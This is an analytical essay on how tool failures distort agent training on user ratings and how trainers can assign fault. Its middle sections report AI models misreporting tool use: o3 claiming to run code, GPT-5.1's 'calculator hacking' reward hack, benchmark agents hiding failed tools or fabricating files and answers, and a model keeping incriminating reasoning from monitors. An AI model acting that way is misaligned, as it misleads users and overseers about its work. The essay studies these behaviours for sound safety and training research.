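Changing the arguments between calls can also be part of a sensible search. In one episode that Wu and colleagues reproduce, the agent asks for the driving distance from St. Petersburg to Appleton, Wisconsin, and the tool finds nothing. The agent tries Milwaukee and then Green Bay, and both fail, so it switches to the flight search and completes a valid plan. The agent made three failed calls in a row to the same tool, but each new city gave it some reason to expect a different reply, which repeating the Appleton request would not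 have done.

The best way to judge a retry is by how often similar retries succeed. A trainer can group retries by tool, error message, waiting time and attempt number, then compare each group's success rate with the break-even chance from the previous section. If a second attempt after a timeout succeeds 20% of the time, it is probably worth a short delay. If retries after an expired login never succeed, they are all pointless until someone logs in again. Repeated checks on a job that is still running do not belong in these groups, because the earlier check did not fail. Agents choose when to retry, so some groups will contain few examples. For tools that only read information, the software can add examples by repeating failed calls in the background.

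A trainer also needs to count episodes where the agent gave up too early. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) tested tool-using models on temporary errors that required a second call. A model trained under clean conditions failed in 808 cases. In 428 of them it made a wrong call, usually to the same tool with a slightly changed argument. In the other 380 it made no call and often told the user to try again later.

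A version trained under randomised conditions failed in 702 cases. It gave up without making a call in about 240 of these (34.2%) and made a wrong call in about 462. All of the improvement came from the agent giving up less often, as wrong calls became slightly more common. A trainer who looked only at wrong calls would have concluded that the training made the agent worse.

### Repeated calls without any ratings

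Models may repeat failed calls even without training on user ratings. Gumaan tested six small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) in a simulated office with twelve tools. For each test, Gumaan changed a correct call so that it would fail, for example by leaving out a required argument. The test then measured how likely the model was to write this exact call, both before and after the transcript included the call and its error message.

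When the transcript included the failure, the models' most likely output repeated the failed call token for token in 19% of cases, compared with 0% without it. The 0% is partly due to the design, because Gumaan wrote the wrong calls instead of taking them from the models' output. The 19% is an average across models that varied widely. The three SmolLM2 models repeated the call in 43%, 41% and 27% of cases, one Qwen model in 3%, and the remaining two models never did.

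The models seem to have copied the text of the call more than they misunderstood the error. When Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, most of the effect remained. By this measure, the call's presence accounts for 83% of the effect.

Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 tasks and varied what the software did after a failed action.

| What the software does | Tasks solved | Failed actions that exactly repeat an earlier one |
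|---|---|---|
| Keeps the action and the error in the transcript | 42% | 31% |
| Also tells the model not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% |
| Replaces the action with a description of the failure | 33% | 16% |
| Deletes the failed step | 33% | 80% |
| Keeps the action but prevents the model from writing it again | 42% | 8% |

Deleting the failed step caused the most repeats. The model always chose its most likely output, so given the same transcript as before, it made the same mistake. Blocking the failed text almost ended the repeats but did not help the model solve more tasks.

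These results apply only in part to outages. The calls in the controlled test were wrong and would have failed every time, while repeating the museum lookup after a timeout might work. Larger models within a family also showed a weaker effect, and Gumaan argues against extrapolating to models far larger than those in the study. Still, a trainer who finds pointless retries should not assume that the ratings caused them. The trainer can test this by giving recorded episodes that stop at the failed call to the model from before and after training on ratings, then counting how often each version repeats the call. Only the difference between the two counts can be due to that training.

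Keeping the error in the transcript can still be better than ending the episode. Wan and colleagues originally stopped an episode when the agent wrote a malformed call or named the wrong tool. At test time, they instead had the software try to repair malformed calls. If the repair failed, or the error was a different kind, the software returned an error message and the agent continued. The average reward on 1,176 questions rose from 0.6986 to 0.7107, or about one more correct answer in every 83 attempts.

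An episode that ended without an answer scored 0, so continuing could hardly have scored worse. Some of the gain may have come from the automatic repairs rather than the agent's response to the message. When Wan and colleagues used the same approach during training, they saw no meaningful improvement. Both their study and Gumaan's involved the agent's own errors. The results are compatible, since an agent that repeats some failed calls can still answer more questions than one that has to stop at the first error.

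Training in one environment may also affect retries in another. Xi and colleagues trained an agent in AlfWorld, a simulated household that returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid action. On a search task, this agent sent nearly identical searches, got the same results and failed. An agent trained on search tasks also failed at first but made its queries more specific and recovered. AlfWorld's uninformative replies may have encouraged the first agent to repeat itself, but this is a single example and Xi and colleagues did not test that cause.

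### The missing experiment

Wu and colleagues showed that frequent tool failures can damage training. Cursor saw a model trained on user signals avoid a useful action, and Gumaan found that small models may repeat failed calls without any training on ratings. Penalties for outages may teach agents to avoid tools or retry pointlessly, but this is still a prediction, because none of these studies trained an agent on user ratings, made its tools fail for reasons outside its control and then counted its calls.

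A trainer could do this with three copies of the museum agent. The first trains with a working lookup. The second trains with a lookup that fails in 10% of calls, some at random and some during long outages. The third also has a working lookup, but the software lowers the same share of its ratings, by the same amount, as the failures do for the second copy, in episodes chosen regardless of whether the agent made a call. The third copy's ratings are similarly noisy, but calling the lookup doesn't make a penalty more likely. If the second copy makes fewer calls after training than the third, noise alone cannot explain the difference.

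All three copies would then answer the same questions with working tools and continue the same recorded episodes after a failed call. Each copy would need about 700 questions to give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the call rate from 90% to 85% at the 5% significance level. The trainer should also repeat each training run several times, since two runs with identical settings can produce different agents. Simulated users would make a first version cheaper, but their designer would have to decide how much an outage lowers a rating, which is part of what the experiment is meant to measure.

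## Documented cases of models misreporting their tool use

A model can misreport its tool use even when every tool works. The museum agent might invent opening hours after a timeout, or it might claim to have checked the museum's website without opening it. Developers and researchers have documented both kinds of behaviour. The difference matters to a trainer because a penalty for outages most directly affects what an agent writes after a failed call.

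### Claims about tools the model had not used

In April 2025 Transluce, a research lab that studies how AI models behave, reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code. The model had no way to run code, so no tool had failed. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for o3's successors, later said that o3 sometimes made false claims about actions it had taken, said it had finished tasks that it hadn't, or made up past experiences.

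No tool call had failed in o3's case, so a penalty for outages could have contributed to its false claims only indirectly. For example, a model trained with a code tool might learn that answers mentioning a test run score well, and keep mentioning one when it has no tool. This is only a possibility. OpenAI's card lists several general sources of deception but does not trace o3's false claims to any one of them.

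GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, used its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call this "calculator hacking" in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The museum agent would be doing something similar if it used its browser to add two numbers, then gave the opening hours from memory as if it had looked them up. A trainer who only counts calls and errors would see nothing wrong, because the tool works and the log shows a successful call.

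Williams and colleagues at OpenAI also tested whether an automated audit could have found the behaviour before release. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. An automated process then searched the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI was not yet tracking. The audit would have found calculator hacking, but they already knew about the problem when they ran the test. They describe the result as limited evidence, based on one fairly common behaviour.

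OpenAI reportedly traced calculator hacking to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour a form of reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the trainer did not intend, but they don't mention a bug or say which reward was involved.

If the reported cause is right, this is the clearest known case of a misplaced reward changing how a model reports its tool use. The bug, unlike an outage, would have raised the score of any episode that contained a call, even a useless one. Training would then have made the simplest browser call that earned the bonus more likely, much as the bonus for image tools led to redundant calls in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*.

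Citations may also have played a part. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists a GPT-5.1 behaviour called "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which suggests that the model was getting around a requirement to cite web pages. OpenAI had already found, in the GPT-5 card, that gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in that family, sometimes decided not to cite sources despite instructions to do so, often because it had no relevant source. A model under that requirement could have a reason to make a browser call that returns nothing citable. However, the category's name is only weak evidence that the citation requirement caused the behaviour.

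### Reports after a tool has failed

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed evidence on failed tools with their benchmark in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* They take the idea of upward deception from research on organisations, where employees sometimes hide bad news from their managers. They gave 11 models 200 tasks, such as answering a question from an attached file, and made each task impossible to complete as requested. The agents could search the web and list the files in a folder, but the software blocked them from reading files with code they wrote.

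Guo and colleagues define upward deception with a function Φ, which is 1 if a task looks successful and 0 if it doesn't. Deception occurs when

Φ(final report, goal) > Φ(record of the episode, goal)

The final report describes a success that the record does not support. The definition covers both fabrication and concealment (omitting or disguising a tool failure), whether or not the model intends to deceive. A user who sees only the final message can rate only what it reports.

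The table shows the range of results for the main measure in each type of task.

| Task | What goes wrong | What counts as deception | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from a file | The file-reading tools return errors | Not reporting the failure | GPT-4.1, 27.5% | Kimi K2, 97.5% |
| Answer from a file | The file opens but lacks the answer | Not reporting the gap | Llama 3.1 405B, 55% | Kimi K2, 90% |
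| Answer from a file | The file can't be opened, but one with a similar name can | Using the other file without saying so | Llama 3.1 405B, 2.5% | GLM-4.5, 90% |
| Download a file, then use it | There is no download tool | Not reporting the failed download | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 30% | Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, 97.5% |
| Download a file, then use it | The file does not exist | Not reporting the failed download | GPT-5, 0% | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, 82.5% |

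The first task is most similar to the museum timeout. The agent receives an error it did not cause and has no other way to read the file, so the best it can do is tell the user. On average, the models failed to tell the user in 62.5% of runs.

Guo and colleagues call the share of runs without such a report the non-failure rate. For the third task they use a decoy fallback rate, the share of runs in which the agent did not report that it couldn't read the file and gave an answer that matched the other file. One of two further measures for the download tasks is the file fabrication rate, the share of runs in which the agent made up a file and presented it as the download. For the file that did not exist, this rate was between 25% and 70% for every model except GPT-5, which scored zero.

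The last measure, the hallucinated-answer rate, covers download tasks whose second part depends on the file's contents. It was above 90% for almost every model, but it seems to count only runs in which the agent did not report the failed download, since Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100% in a test where it reported the failure 70% of the time. If so, agents that don't report a missing file nearly always invent an answer based on it.

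Guo and colleagues counted an agent as honest if it disclosed that it had guessed or simulated a result, and even a hint inside a made-up file was enough. GPT-5 often wrote such files but labelled them as synthetic. GPT-5 also judged the whole benchmark, including its own answers, so its low scores warrant some caution.

No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Llama 3.1 405B almost never used the similarly named file but hid the missing download tool in 39 of 40 runs. GPT-5 always reported that a file did not exist, yet failed to report broken reading tools in 62.5% of runs. A trainer who tested GPT-5 only on nonexistent files would have found no misreporting. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence of how current models would score.

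### How the instructions change the reports

Guo and colleagues also reworded the tasks for three of the models with high rates. The numbers below are the shares of runs without an honest report, before and after each change.

| Change to the instructions | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | Kimi K2 | GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the required answer format | 87.5% → 47.5% | 95% → 72.5% | 87.5% → 52.5% |
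| Remove the task that follows the download | 90% → 70% | 90% → 76.3% | 62.5% → 60% |
| Remove hints about the file's contents | 90% → 90% | 90% → 88.8% | 62.5% → 70% |
| Tell the agent not to guess and to report problems | 63.8% → 25% | 83.3% → 50% | 77.5% → 30% |

The effect of the answer format matters especially for products. Many of the tasks required the agent to choose one of several options or reply only with structured data, which may leave no room for an explanation. If the museum app accepts only an opening and a closing time, an agent whose lookup has timed out must either break the format or invent the hours. Some of what the benchmark counts as deception may therefore be the agent following a badly designed instruction. But after Guo and colleagues removed the format requirement, between 47.5% and 72.5% of runs still lacked an honest report.

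Removing the follow-up task led the agents to report failed downloads somewhat more often, but it did not reduce how often they made up files, so they were apparently not doing this only to get on with the next step. The rate of made-up files stayed at 52.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus and rose from 51.3% to 56.3% for Kimi K2 and from 40% to 46.3% for GLM-4.5.

Telling the agents directly to report problems produced the largest relative reduction, lowering the rates by 40% to 61%, and required no training. Evidently, the models could have reported the failures in many of the runs where they had not done so. Even with this instruction, Kimi K2 gave no honest report in half of its runs.

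### Rates in real traffic

Benchmarks with broken tools show how a model responds to failures, but not how often users receive false reports. OpenAI has published two sets of estimates from ChatGPT traffic.

For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI used a monitor that read each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of those from a near-final version of gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI counts a response as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, so these figures include much more than tool use, and some of the cases are minor.

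On an internal test set, 81% of the responses the monitor flagged were deceptive (its precision), and it caught 84% of the deceptive responses (its recall). Precision depends on how common deception is in the data, so the 81% may not hold for real traffic. If the monitor catches 84% of deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, the true rates would be about 4.6% for o3 and 1.3% for gpt-5-thinking. That would hardly change the estimate for o3 but would lower the one for gpt-5-thinking by more than a third.

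Williams and colleagues give separate figures for tool use. They used GPT-5 Thinking to grade responses from later models and recorded incidents per 100,000 responses. They made their forecasts for GPT-5.4 by having it continue conversations that users had with GPT-5.2.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating tool outputs or inventing tool-backed results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
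| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Claiming to have completed a task without doing so | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Claiming to be working in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |

The first row is the closest available measure of fabrication in a widely used product. GPT-5.4 misstated or invented a tool result in 206.8 of every 100,000 responses, or about one in 480. That is rare, but more than three times the rate for GPT-5.2. The forecast, which used conversations with GPT-5.2, was close to the actual rate, so a change in what users asked for probably doesn't explain the increase. A difference between the models is more likely, though changes to OpenAI's instructions to its models could have contributed.

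Before GPT-5.4's release, OpenAI ran an earlier version of this simulation and concluded that very significant increases in misaligned behaviour were unlikely, especially in the most concerning categories. Whether a threefold rise in a rare behaviour contradicts that conclusion depends on how serious one considers false reports about tools. The forecast for calculator hacking was also too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, including tools that behaved differently than in the product.

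These rates probably understate the problem for agents. The denominator includes responses in which the model had no reason to call a tool. Williams and colleagues also left out business accounts, conversations with file attachments, and use of OpenAI's API and its coding agent, Codex. The data therefore omit much of the work that involves long chains of tool calls.

The graders recorded whether a response misrepresented a tool result, not whether the tool had failed. The link to tool failures comes from a separate experiment on coding tasks by OpenAI employees. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate tool replies and gave it the original conversations, partly so that it could reproduce service failures and connection problems. They explain that "unexpected tool failures often induce misalignment". This is the most direct statement from a developer that tool failures lead to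 bad behaviour in real use, but they don't report how often this happens.

GPT-5.4 asked for needless confirmation less than half as often as GPT-5.2 but misreported tool results more often, so these behaviours can move in different directions. A model that keeps asking questions puts off work for which it might be penalised, as Cursor's Composer did. There is no evidence in these figures that one change caused the other.

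OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The measure covers misaligned behaviour in general, so it does not show how often either model made false reports about tools.

OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. Monitors that rely on it may therefore miss more cases than they did with o3. False reports about tools are easier to check than most other forms of deception, because the software keeps its own record of each call. If the museum agent reports looking up today's hours, the log shows whether it made the call and what came back, whatever the agent wrote in its reasoning.

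### What could have caused the misreports

None of these studies isolates the cause of the behaviour it describes. Guo and colleagues suggest two factors but did not train a model to test either.

One possible explanation is that tool errors are weak signals. An error usually reaches the agent as a short piece of text among many others, with no penalty or instruction about what to do next, so the agent may treat it as a small glitch and fill the gap with information it already has. The results offer some support for this. Ten of the 11 models were more likely not to mention the problem when the file opened but lacked the answer, which produced no error message, than when the reading tools returned errors. However, the tasks also differed in other ways, so the missing message may not be the reason.

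But in the logs that Guo and colleagues reproduce, agents often recorded the problem. In one case, an agent looking up a drug's dose wrote "Dose found: None" and then gave a specific dose. A clearer error message might not have helped, because the agent already had the relevant information and left it out of the report. Weak error messages also can't explain calculator hacking or o3's claims about code, since neither involved an error.

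Guo and colleagues' other proposed explanation is that developers train models to give answers that look helpful and complete, while putting less weight on whether the answers rest on real evidence. This could apply to all the cases, but it doesn't identify who or what rewarded the appearance of success, which might have been users, paid raters or an automatic grader.

OpenAI puts more emphasis on graders, explaining in the GPT-5 system card that models can learn during reinforcement learning to be overconfident, cheat or trick a fallible grader, because a successful attempt earns a high reward. A grader that checks only the final answer can't distinguish an answer the model computed from one it looked up or guessed. If a guess is right 30% of the time and an honest admission of failure always scores zero, guessing earns more reward on average.

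Some indirect evidence supports this explanation. OpenAI rewarded gpt-5-thinking for admitting that it could not complete certain tasks, and the model's rate of deception with broken browsing tools was 11%, compared with 61% for o3. This suggests that rewards can change how a model reports failures. It doesn't establish that a faulty reward caused o3's behaviour, and the two models differ in much more than this training. Calculator hacking would be stronger evidence if OpenAI confirmed the reported bug, because that would link the behaviour to a specific reward.

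Models may also misreport their tool use because they imitate human text. OpenAI notes that models may learn some deception from deceptive text in their training data, but imitating honest text could also produce false claims. A programmer who posts "I ran this and it works" has usually run the code, while a model that writes the same sentence may not have. Imitation seems especially plausible for claims of first-hand experiences in the physical world, which Williams and colleagues found in 34.5 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses. It is a less plausible explanation for calculator hacking, since people don't normally use a web browser to add numbers and then pretend to have searched.

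The evidence for user ratings as a cause is the weakest of all. The GPT-5 card describes using signals from users, including how often they switch models and which responses they prefer, to train the router, the part of ChatGPT that chooses which model will answer. OpenAI does not mention these signals in its account of deception. The models in Guo and colleagues' benchmark come from eight developers, and the benchmark itself involved no ratings.

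User ratings could still have contributed. Ratings like the hypothetical ones for the museum agent would reinforce fabrication wherever it already occurs, but they don't show that fabrication began or grew because of user ratings in any of the models above.

The causes may also build on one another. A model could first learn to make false claims about tools by imitating human text. Graders or users who believe those claims would then make them more common, and a rigid answer format could prompt them after training. In that case, there would be no single cause, though a trainer would still want to know which stage of training contributed most.

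Developers can also use the before-and-after comparison suggested for pointless retries to find the source of false reports, by applying it to each stage of training and checking the final reports against the tool logs. If false reports are already common before any reinforcement learning, imitation is the likely source. If they increase during training with automatic graders, the graders are the first thing to check. User ratings are the most likely cause only if the increase comes in the stage that uses them.

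## Deciding whose fault a failed call was

Correcting for tool failures requires judging both what caused each failed call and how well the agent responded. The museum agent can be at fault for inventing opening hours after a timeout, even if it didn't cause the timeout.

### From a log to a verdict

A trainer can reach both judgements in five steps:

1. Record every call with its arguments, start time, duration, status and raw output.
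2. Find the calls that failed, including those that returned wrong data without an error.
3. Decide who caused each failure.
4. Decide whether the failure changed the outcome for the user.
5. Judge the agent's response, whatever the answer to step 3.

The record should include the tool's reply before any software shortens or reformats it for the agent. Otherwise, a bug like the one in OpenRouter's parser can be mistaken for an agent fault. The trainer should also keep the tool's description as the agent saw it, because blame for a wrong argument depends on whether the agent had been told the right one.

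Such logs quickly become too long to read. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, recorded 275 runs of five applications built from several cooperating agents. The median log was about 108,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and the longest about 638,000. They also made a short version of each log, with one line per step giving the step's status, duration, output size and number of identical repeats. The strongest model they tested diagnosed failures about as well from the short versions as from the full logs, and diagnosing the whole set cost $1.91 instead of $16.45.

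Errors and timeouts are easy to find in a log. Finding wrong data requires checking the content, such as whether the date in the reply matches the date in the request, or whether a second source agrees. The agent's own messages are a poor substitute for these checks. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) reports an experiment in which six models ran 1,920 trials of 24 multi-step tasks, with one call made to fail in most of them. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of the fault-free trials in which the call being checked had worked.

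For step 4, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, give a precise definition. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the recorded episode τ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the same episode with the mistake at step t corrected and the later steps adjusted to follow from the correction. The mistake is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts as the cause. The definition covers only agents' actions, but a trainer can apply the same idea to a tool's reply by replacing the timeout with the hours the service should have returned. If the visitor would still have received a wrong answer, the timeout did not determine the outcome.

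Choosing the earliest step can mislead when the rule doesn't require that step to be a mistake. *HPFA* (2026), which also treats tool outputs as steps, looks for the earliest step whose replacement can rescue the result. If the museum's website was working while the lookup was down, replacing the agent's first action, the lookup call, with a visit to the website would have rescued the episode. Under this rule, the lookup call would be at fault even though it was sensible. *DeFA* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether a correct alternative was feasible at that point. A trainer needs to ask the stricter question of whether the agent had any reason to prefer the alternative, given what it knew then.

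Step 5 works best with simple questions. Kraishan records separately whether the agent noticed the failure, changed its next action, recovered the task or kept calling the same tool. A trainer would also want to know whether the final message reported the failure. When Kraishan sorted reactions into "none", "acknowledged" and "explained away", a person and a model judge agreed poorly, with a Cohen's κ of 0.47 (κ is agreement corrected for chance, and 1 is perfect). They agreed better on the yes-or-no question of whether the agent had treated the result as a problem, matching in 85.9% of cases, with a κ of 0.69.

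### Difficult cases

An error code identifies the kind of failure better than its cause. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), a collection of agent logs with labelled errors, has separate categories for rate limits, failed authentication, service errors, missing resources and timeouts. Any of these could be the agent's fault or an external one. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), blaming the last visible error "confuses detection with cause".

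| Failure and suspected cause | Evidence to look for | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit, after the agent sent many calls | Calls per session, the limit, and whether sessions share it | Agent fault if it exceeded a limit it knew of or ignored a stated waiting time; external fault if other sessions used up the quota |
| Timeout, on a command the agent made too slow | Running time of a simple command on the same machine, and of a narrower version of this one | Agent fault if both finish normally; external fault if everything was slow |
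| Server error, after a wrong argument | The tool's description, and the result of the same call with the argument corrected | Agent fault if the description gave the right form; external fault if it was missing or wrong |
| Stale data | A date in the reply, and a second source among the agent's tools | External cause; agent fault in the response if it ignored a sign that the data were old |
| Outage, with a working alternative | The state of both tools at that moment, and the agent's list of tools | External cause; agent fault in the response if it gave up without trying the alternative |
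| Outage, with no alternative | The same | External fault; a clear report is the right response |

Suppose the lookup service allows the museum app 40 calls a minute, and ten sessions make five calls each in the same minute. The service refuses the last ten calls, although no agent made too many. The company could have prevented this by queuing the calls, but the agents could not, so the refusals are external faults. If one agent had made 45 of the 50 calls by looking up 45 dates one at a time, any refusals in its own episode would be its fault, but those in the other sessions would still be external faults.

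A server error is easy to misjudge because an error code in the 500s conventionally means the server is at fault. If the agent wrote "12/10/2026" where the description asked for "2026-10-12", and the server crashed instead of rejecting the date, the server has a bug, but the agent still caused the failure and could have prevented it by following the description.

Whether the agent is at fault for relying on stale data depends on what it could see. A reply marked "last updated March 2024" gives the agent good reason to check holiday hours elsewhere. Without a date, the agent has little reason to doubt the reply unless it contradicts something else in the conversation. The wrong values in Kraishan's trials sometimes contradicted other information in this way, such as when a car's fuel level exceeded the size of its tank.

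### Testing the cause

The provider's own outage records are the easiest evidence to check, since software can match their times against the log. But a provider may publish them hours later, round the times, or leave out a fault that affected only some customers. A recorded outage at the time of the failed call therefore strongly supports an external fault, while the lack of one is only weak evidence against the agent.

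Logs from other sessions can fill some of these gaps. If the lookup normally fails in 2% of calls, and 45 of the 60 calls from other sessions failed in the same five minutes, a mistake peculiar to one episode is very unlikely to be the cause. This comparison is easy once the logs exist, though a rarely used tool may have no other calls to compare. It can also mislead, because the sessions usually run the same model. If an update makes the agent write dates in the wrong format, all the sessions will start failing together, and the log will look like an outage. The company can guard against this by sending a test call with known good arguments every minute.

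Replaying a failed call works best alongside a known good call. If the replay fails and the good call succeeds, the fault is probably in the failed call itself. If both fail, the service is probably down. If both succeed, the original fault was temporary, but the agent may still have caused it by overloading the service. A rate-limited call will succeed an hour later no matter who used up the quota, so the replay should follow the failure as closely as possible. For a tool that only reads information, this takes one or two extra calls. Replaying a booking or a payment could repeat the action, so those tools need a test account.

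Rerunning the episode with a working tool is the most direct test of whether the failure mattered. The trainer keeps everything up to the failed call, substitutes a correct reply and lets the agent continue. Each test requires another model run, and the remaining tools must behave as they did in the original episode. A more serious problem is that an agent can act differently each time it runs. Kraishan found that two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, with individual models ranging from 41.7% to 84.4%.

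A single successful rerun therefore proves little. An agent that completes a task by luck 10% of the time has a 65% chance of completing it at least once in ten reruns. The trainer should compare success rates with the tool working and with it broken. In Kraishan's trials, 39.9% of runs with a missing tool ended in the same state as a fault-free run, as did 59.6% of those with a timeout. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing these rates from a 63.3% baseline at the 5% significance level, a trainer would need about 70 runs per condition for the missing tool and about 2,700 for the timeout. That is practical for a common type of failure but not for every bad rating.

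*ProbeAgent* (2026) tests a suspected agent fault on a new task instead. It builds a related environment, checks that the task there can be tested properly, and observes whether the agent makes the same error. If a trainer suspects that the museum agent writes dates wrongly, the second task could be set in a theatre with a working lookup. A repeated error would suggest that the agent is at fault, though one correct date would not rule that out.

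### How accurately people and models find the cause

Experts take a long time to assign fault and are often unsure of their verdicts. Zhang, Yin and colleagues had three experts annotate 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems for the Who&When dataset. The work took 84.3 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure, and the annotators marked between 15% and 30% of their verdicts as uncertain. Part of the difficulty was deciding whether the agent or its environment was at fault, as a trainer must do with tools. When an agent had not found some information online, the annotators had to visit the websites to see whether it was there. For TRAIL, annotation took 30 to 40 minutes per log. At that speed, annotating 10,000 badly rated episodes would take at least 5,000 hours.

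Language models are much cheaper but have done poorly. On Who&When, the best method for finding the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for finding the decisive step was right 14.2% of the time. Accuracy at finding that step was close to zero in the longest logs. TRAIL's main test is to name the type and location of each of 841 errors in 148 logs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested, scored 18% on logs of web research and 5% on logs of software repair.

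Those judges are from 2025 or earlier, and some later methods do better. *AgentRx* (2026) examined failures on tau-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline or a shop. A plain model judge found the critical step in 29.9% of cases and the type of failure in 30.8%. When the judge also received a list of constraints the agent had violated, the best scores were 42.7% and 47%.

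Accuracy is much higher on errors that researchers insert deliberately. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple statistical model on annotated failures to rank the steps of a log by their wording. It found the exact step in 90.86% of failures with inserted errors but in only 27.06% of natural ones. The natural logs were also longer, with about 27 candidate steps each instead of six, and the model had far fewer of them to learn from. Even so, a trainer who checks a judge only on inserted faults could badly overestimate how well it will work on real episodes.

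Zhang, Li and colleagues come closest to testing judges on external faults. They ran each input once normally and once with one of ten faults, such as a tool error, a delay or a corrupted reply. DeepSeek-v4-pro, their strongest judge, identified the right fault in 24.8% of cases, the right component in 31% and both in 22%. Its accuracy depended heavily on whether the fault left an explicit error. The right answer was among its top three for 24 of 25 tool errors, but for only four of 25 corrupted outputs. It correctly labelled 22 of 25 normal runs. On a second run, 48% of its first choices changed, although its overall accuracy hardly did.

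None of these results shows how often a judge can separate external faults from agent faults in ordinary sessions. The Who&When annotators had to name a responsible agent for every failure, and all the faults that Zhang, Li and colleagues introduced were external. A copy of tau-bench's instructions on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, describes a script that does try to make this distinction. It has a language model assign each failure to the user, the agent or the environment, with a warning that the model may be wrong. The script then classifies the fault as a partly completed goal, a wrong tool, a wrong argument or an unintended action. All four describe what an agent did, so a timeout fits none of them well. The benchmark itself can also be at fault. Princeton's *Benchmark* page on the original airline tasks lists known problems with 24 of the 50, including incorrect answer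 keys.

Judges are more useful for finding patterns than for deciding individual cases. On one system's logs in Who&When, all three methods correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often, even though they were wrong about many individual cases. A trainer could use a similar judge to find which tool causes the most trouble, then apply the stronger tests to that tool.

### How a judge's errors reach the training data

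Suppose 1,000 badly rated episodes each contain a failed call, and 200 of these failures are external. A judge recognises 80% of the external faults and mistakes 10% of the agent faults for external ones. These numbers are invented, and the judge is more accurate than most of the results above suggest.

| True cause | Episodes | Judged external | Judged the agent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| External fault | 200 | 160 | 40 |
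| Agent fault | 800 | 80 | 720 |

The judge is right in 88% of cases. If the trainer excuses every episode judged external, the share of penalties that are misplaced falls from 20% to about 5% (40 of 760). But a third of the excused episodes (80 of 240) contain a mistake that the agent will not learn to avoid. If only 50 of the 1,000 failures were external, the same judge would excuse 135 episodes, and 70% of those (95) would be the agent's fault.

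A trainer can demand more evidence before excusing an episode, but will then penalise the agent for more outages. Mittal and colleagues made a similar trade-off with the classifier that sorted their Reddit posts. They kept only its more confident labels, of which 95% were correct, and accepted that it would find 66% of what the human annotators had found.

Errors that follow a pattern do more harm than random ones. Suppose the judge tends to believe the agent's final message. It excuses 30% of agent faults when the agent blames the service, and 5% when it doesn't. If the agent blames the service in a fifth of its messages, the average is still 10%, so the table looks the same. But the agent now escapes a penalty six times as often when it blames the service, so training will make it do this more. The judge should therefore decide the cause from the tool records alone and see the final message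 only when it assesses the response.

### Coping with bad tools is part of the job

A good argument against excusing failures too readily is that tools will keep failing after training. A visitor who needs a museum's opening hours is better served by an agent that tries the museum's website than by one that stops at the first timeout. If the trainer excuses every episode with an outage, the agent gets no credit for finding another way and no penalty for giving up.

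Agents can evidently learn to recover from tool failures. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) trained models on more than 50,000 example episodes of such recoveries. In a test, one of these models, based on Gemma 3 12B, recovered from 89.68% of failures, compared with 23.75% for the untrained model and 32.76% for a version trained only on successful tool use. The trained model could also look up the most similar of 55 stored failures while it worked, and without this, it recovered from 61.4%. It averaged about 3.2 steps per task, compared with 2.1 for the untrained model.

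These figures probably overstate what would happen with live services, because GPT-5 wrote the example recoveries, simulated the tools and graded the results. The training also used demonstrations, not user ratings. Still, the size of the difference suggests that not every failure to recover is bad luck.

What counts as coping with a failed call depends on the fault. In Kraishan's trials, timeouts happened once and later calls worked normally, so it was reasonable to try again. A missing tool stayed missing, and was the only fault that clearly lowered recovery. An agent that has lost its only source of opening hours deserves more leniency than one that gives up after a single brief timeout.

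To test whether the agent could have coped with the failure, a trainer can rerun the episode several times from the failed call, with the tool still broken. If seven of ten continuations find the right hours, the original agent should probably have found them too. If none do, it is reasonable to excuse the agent, although one with a 26% chance of success on each try would still fail all ten about 5% of the time.

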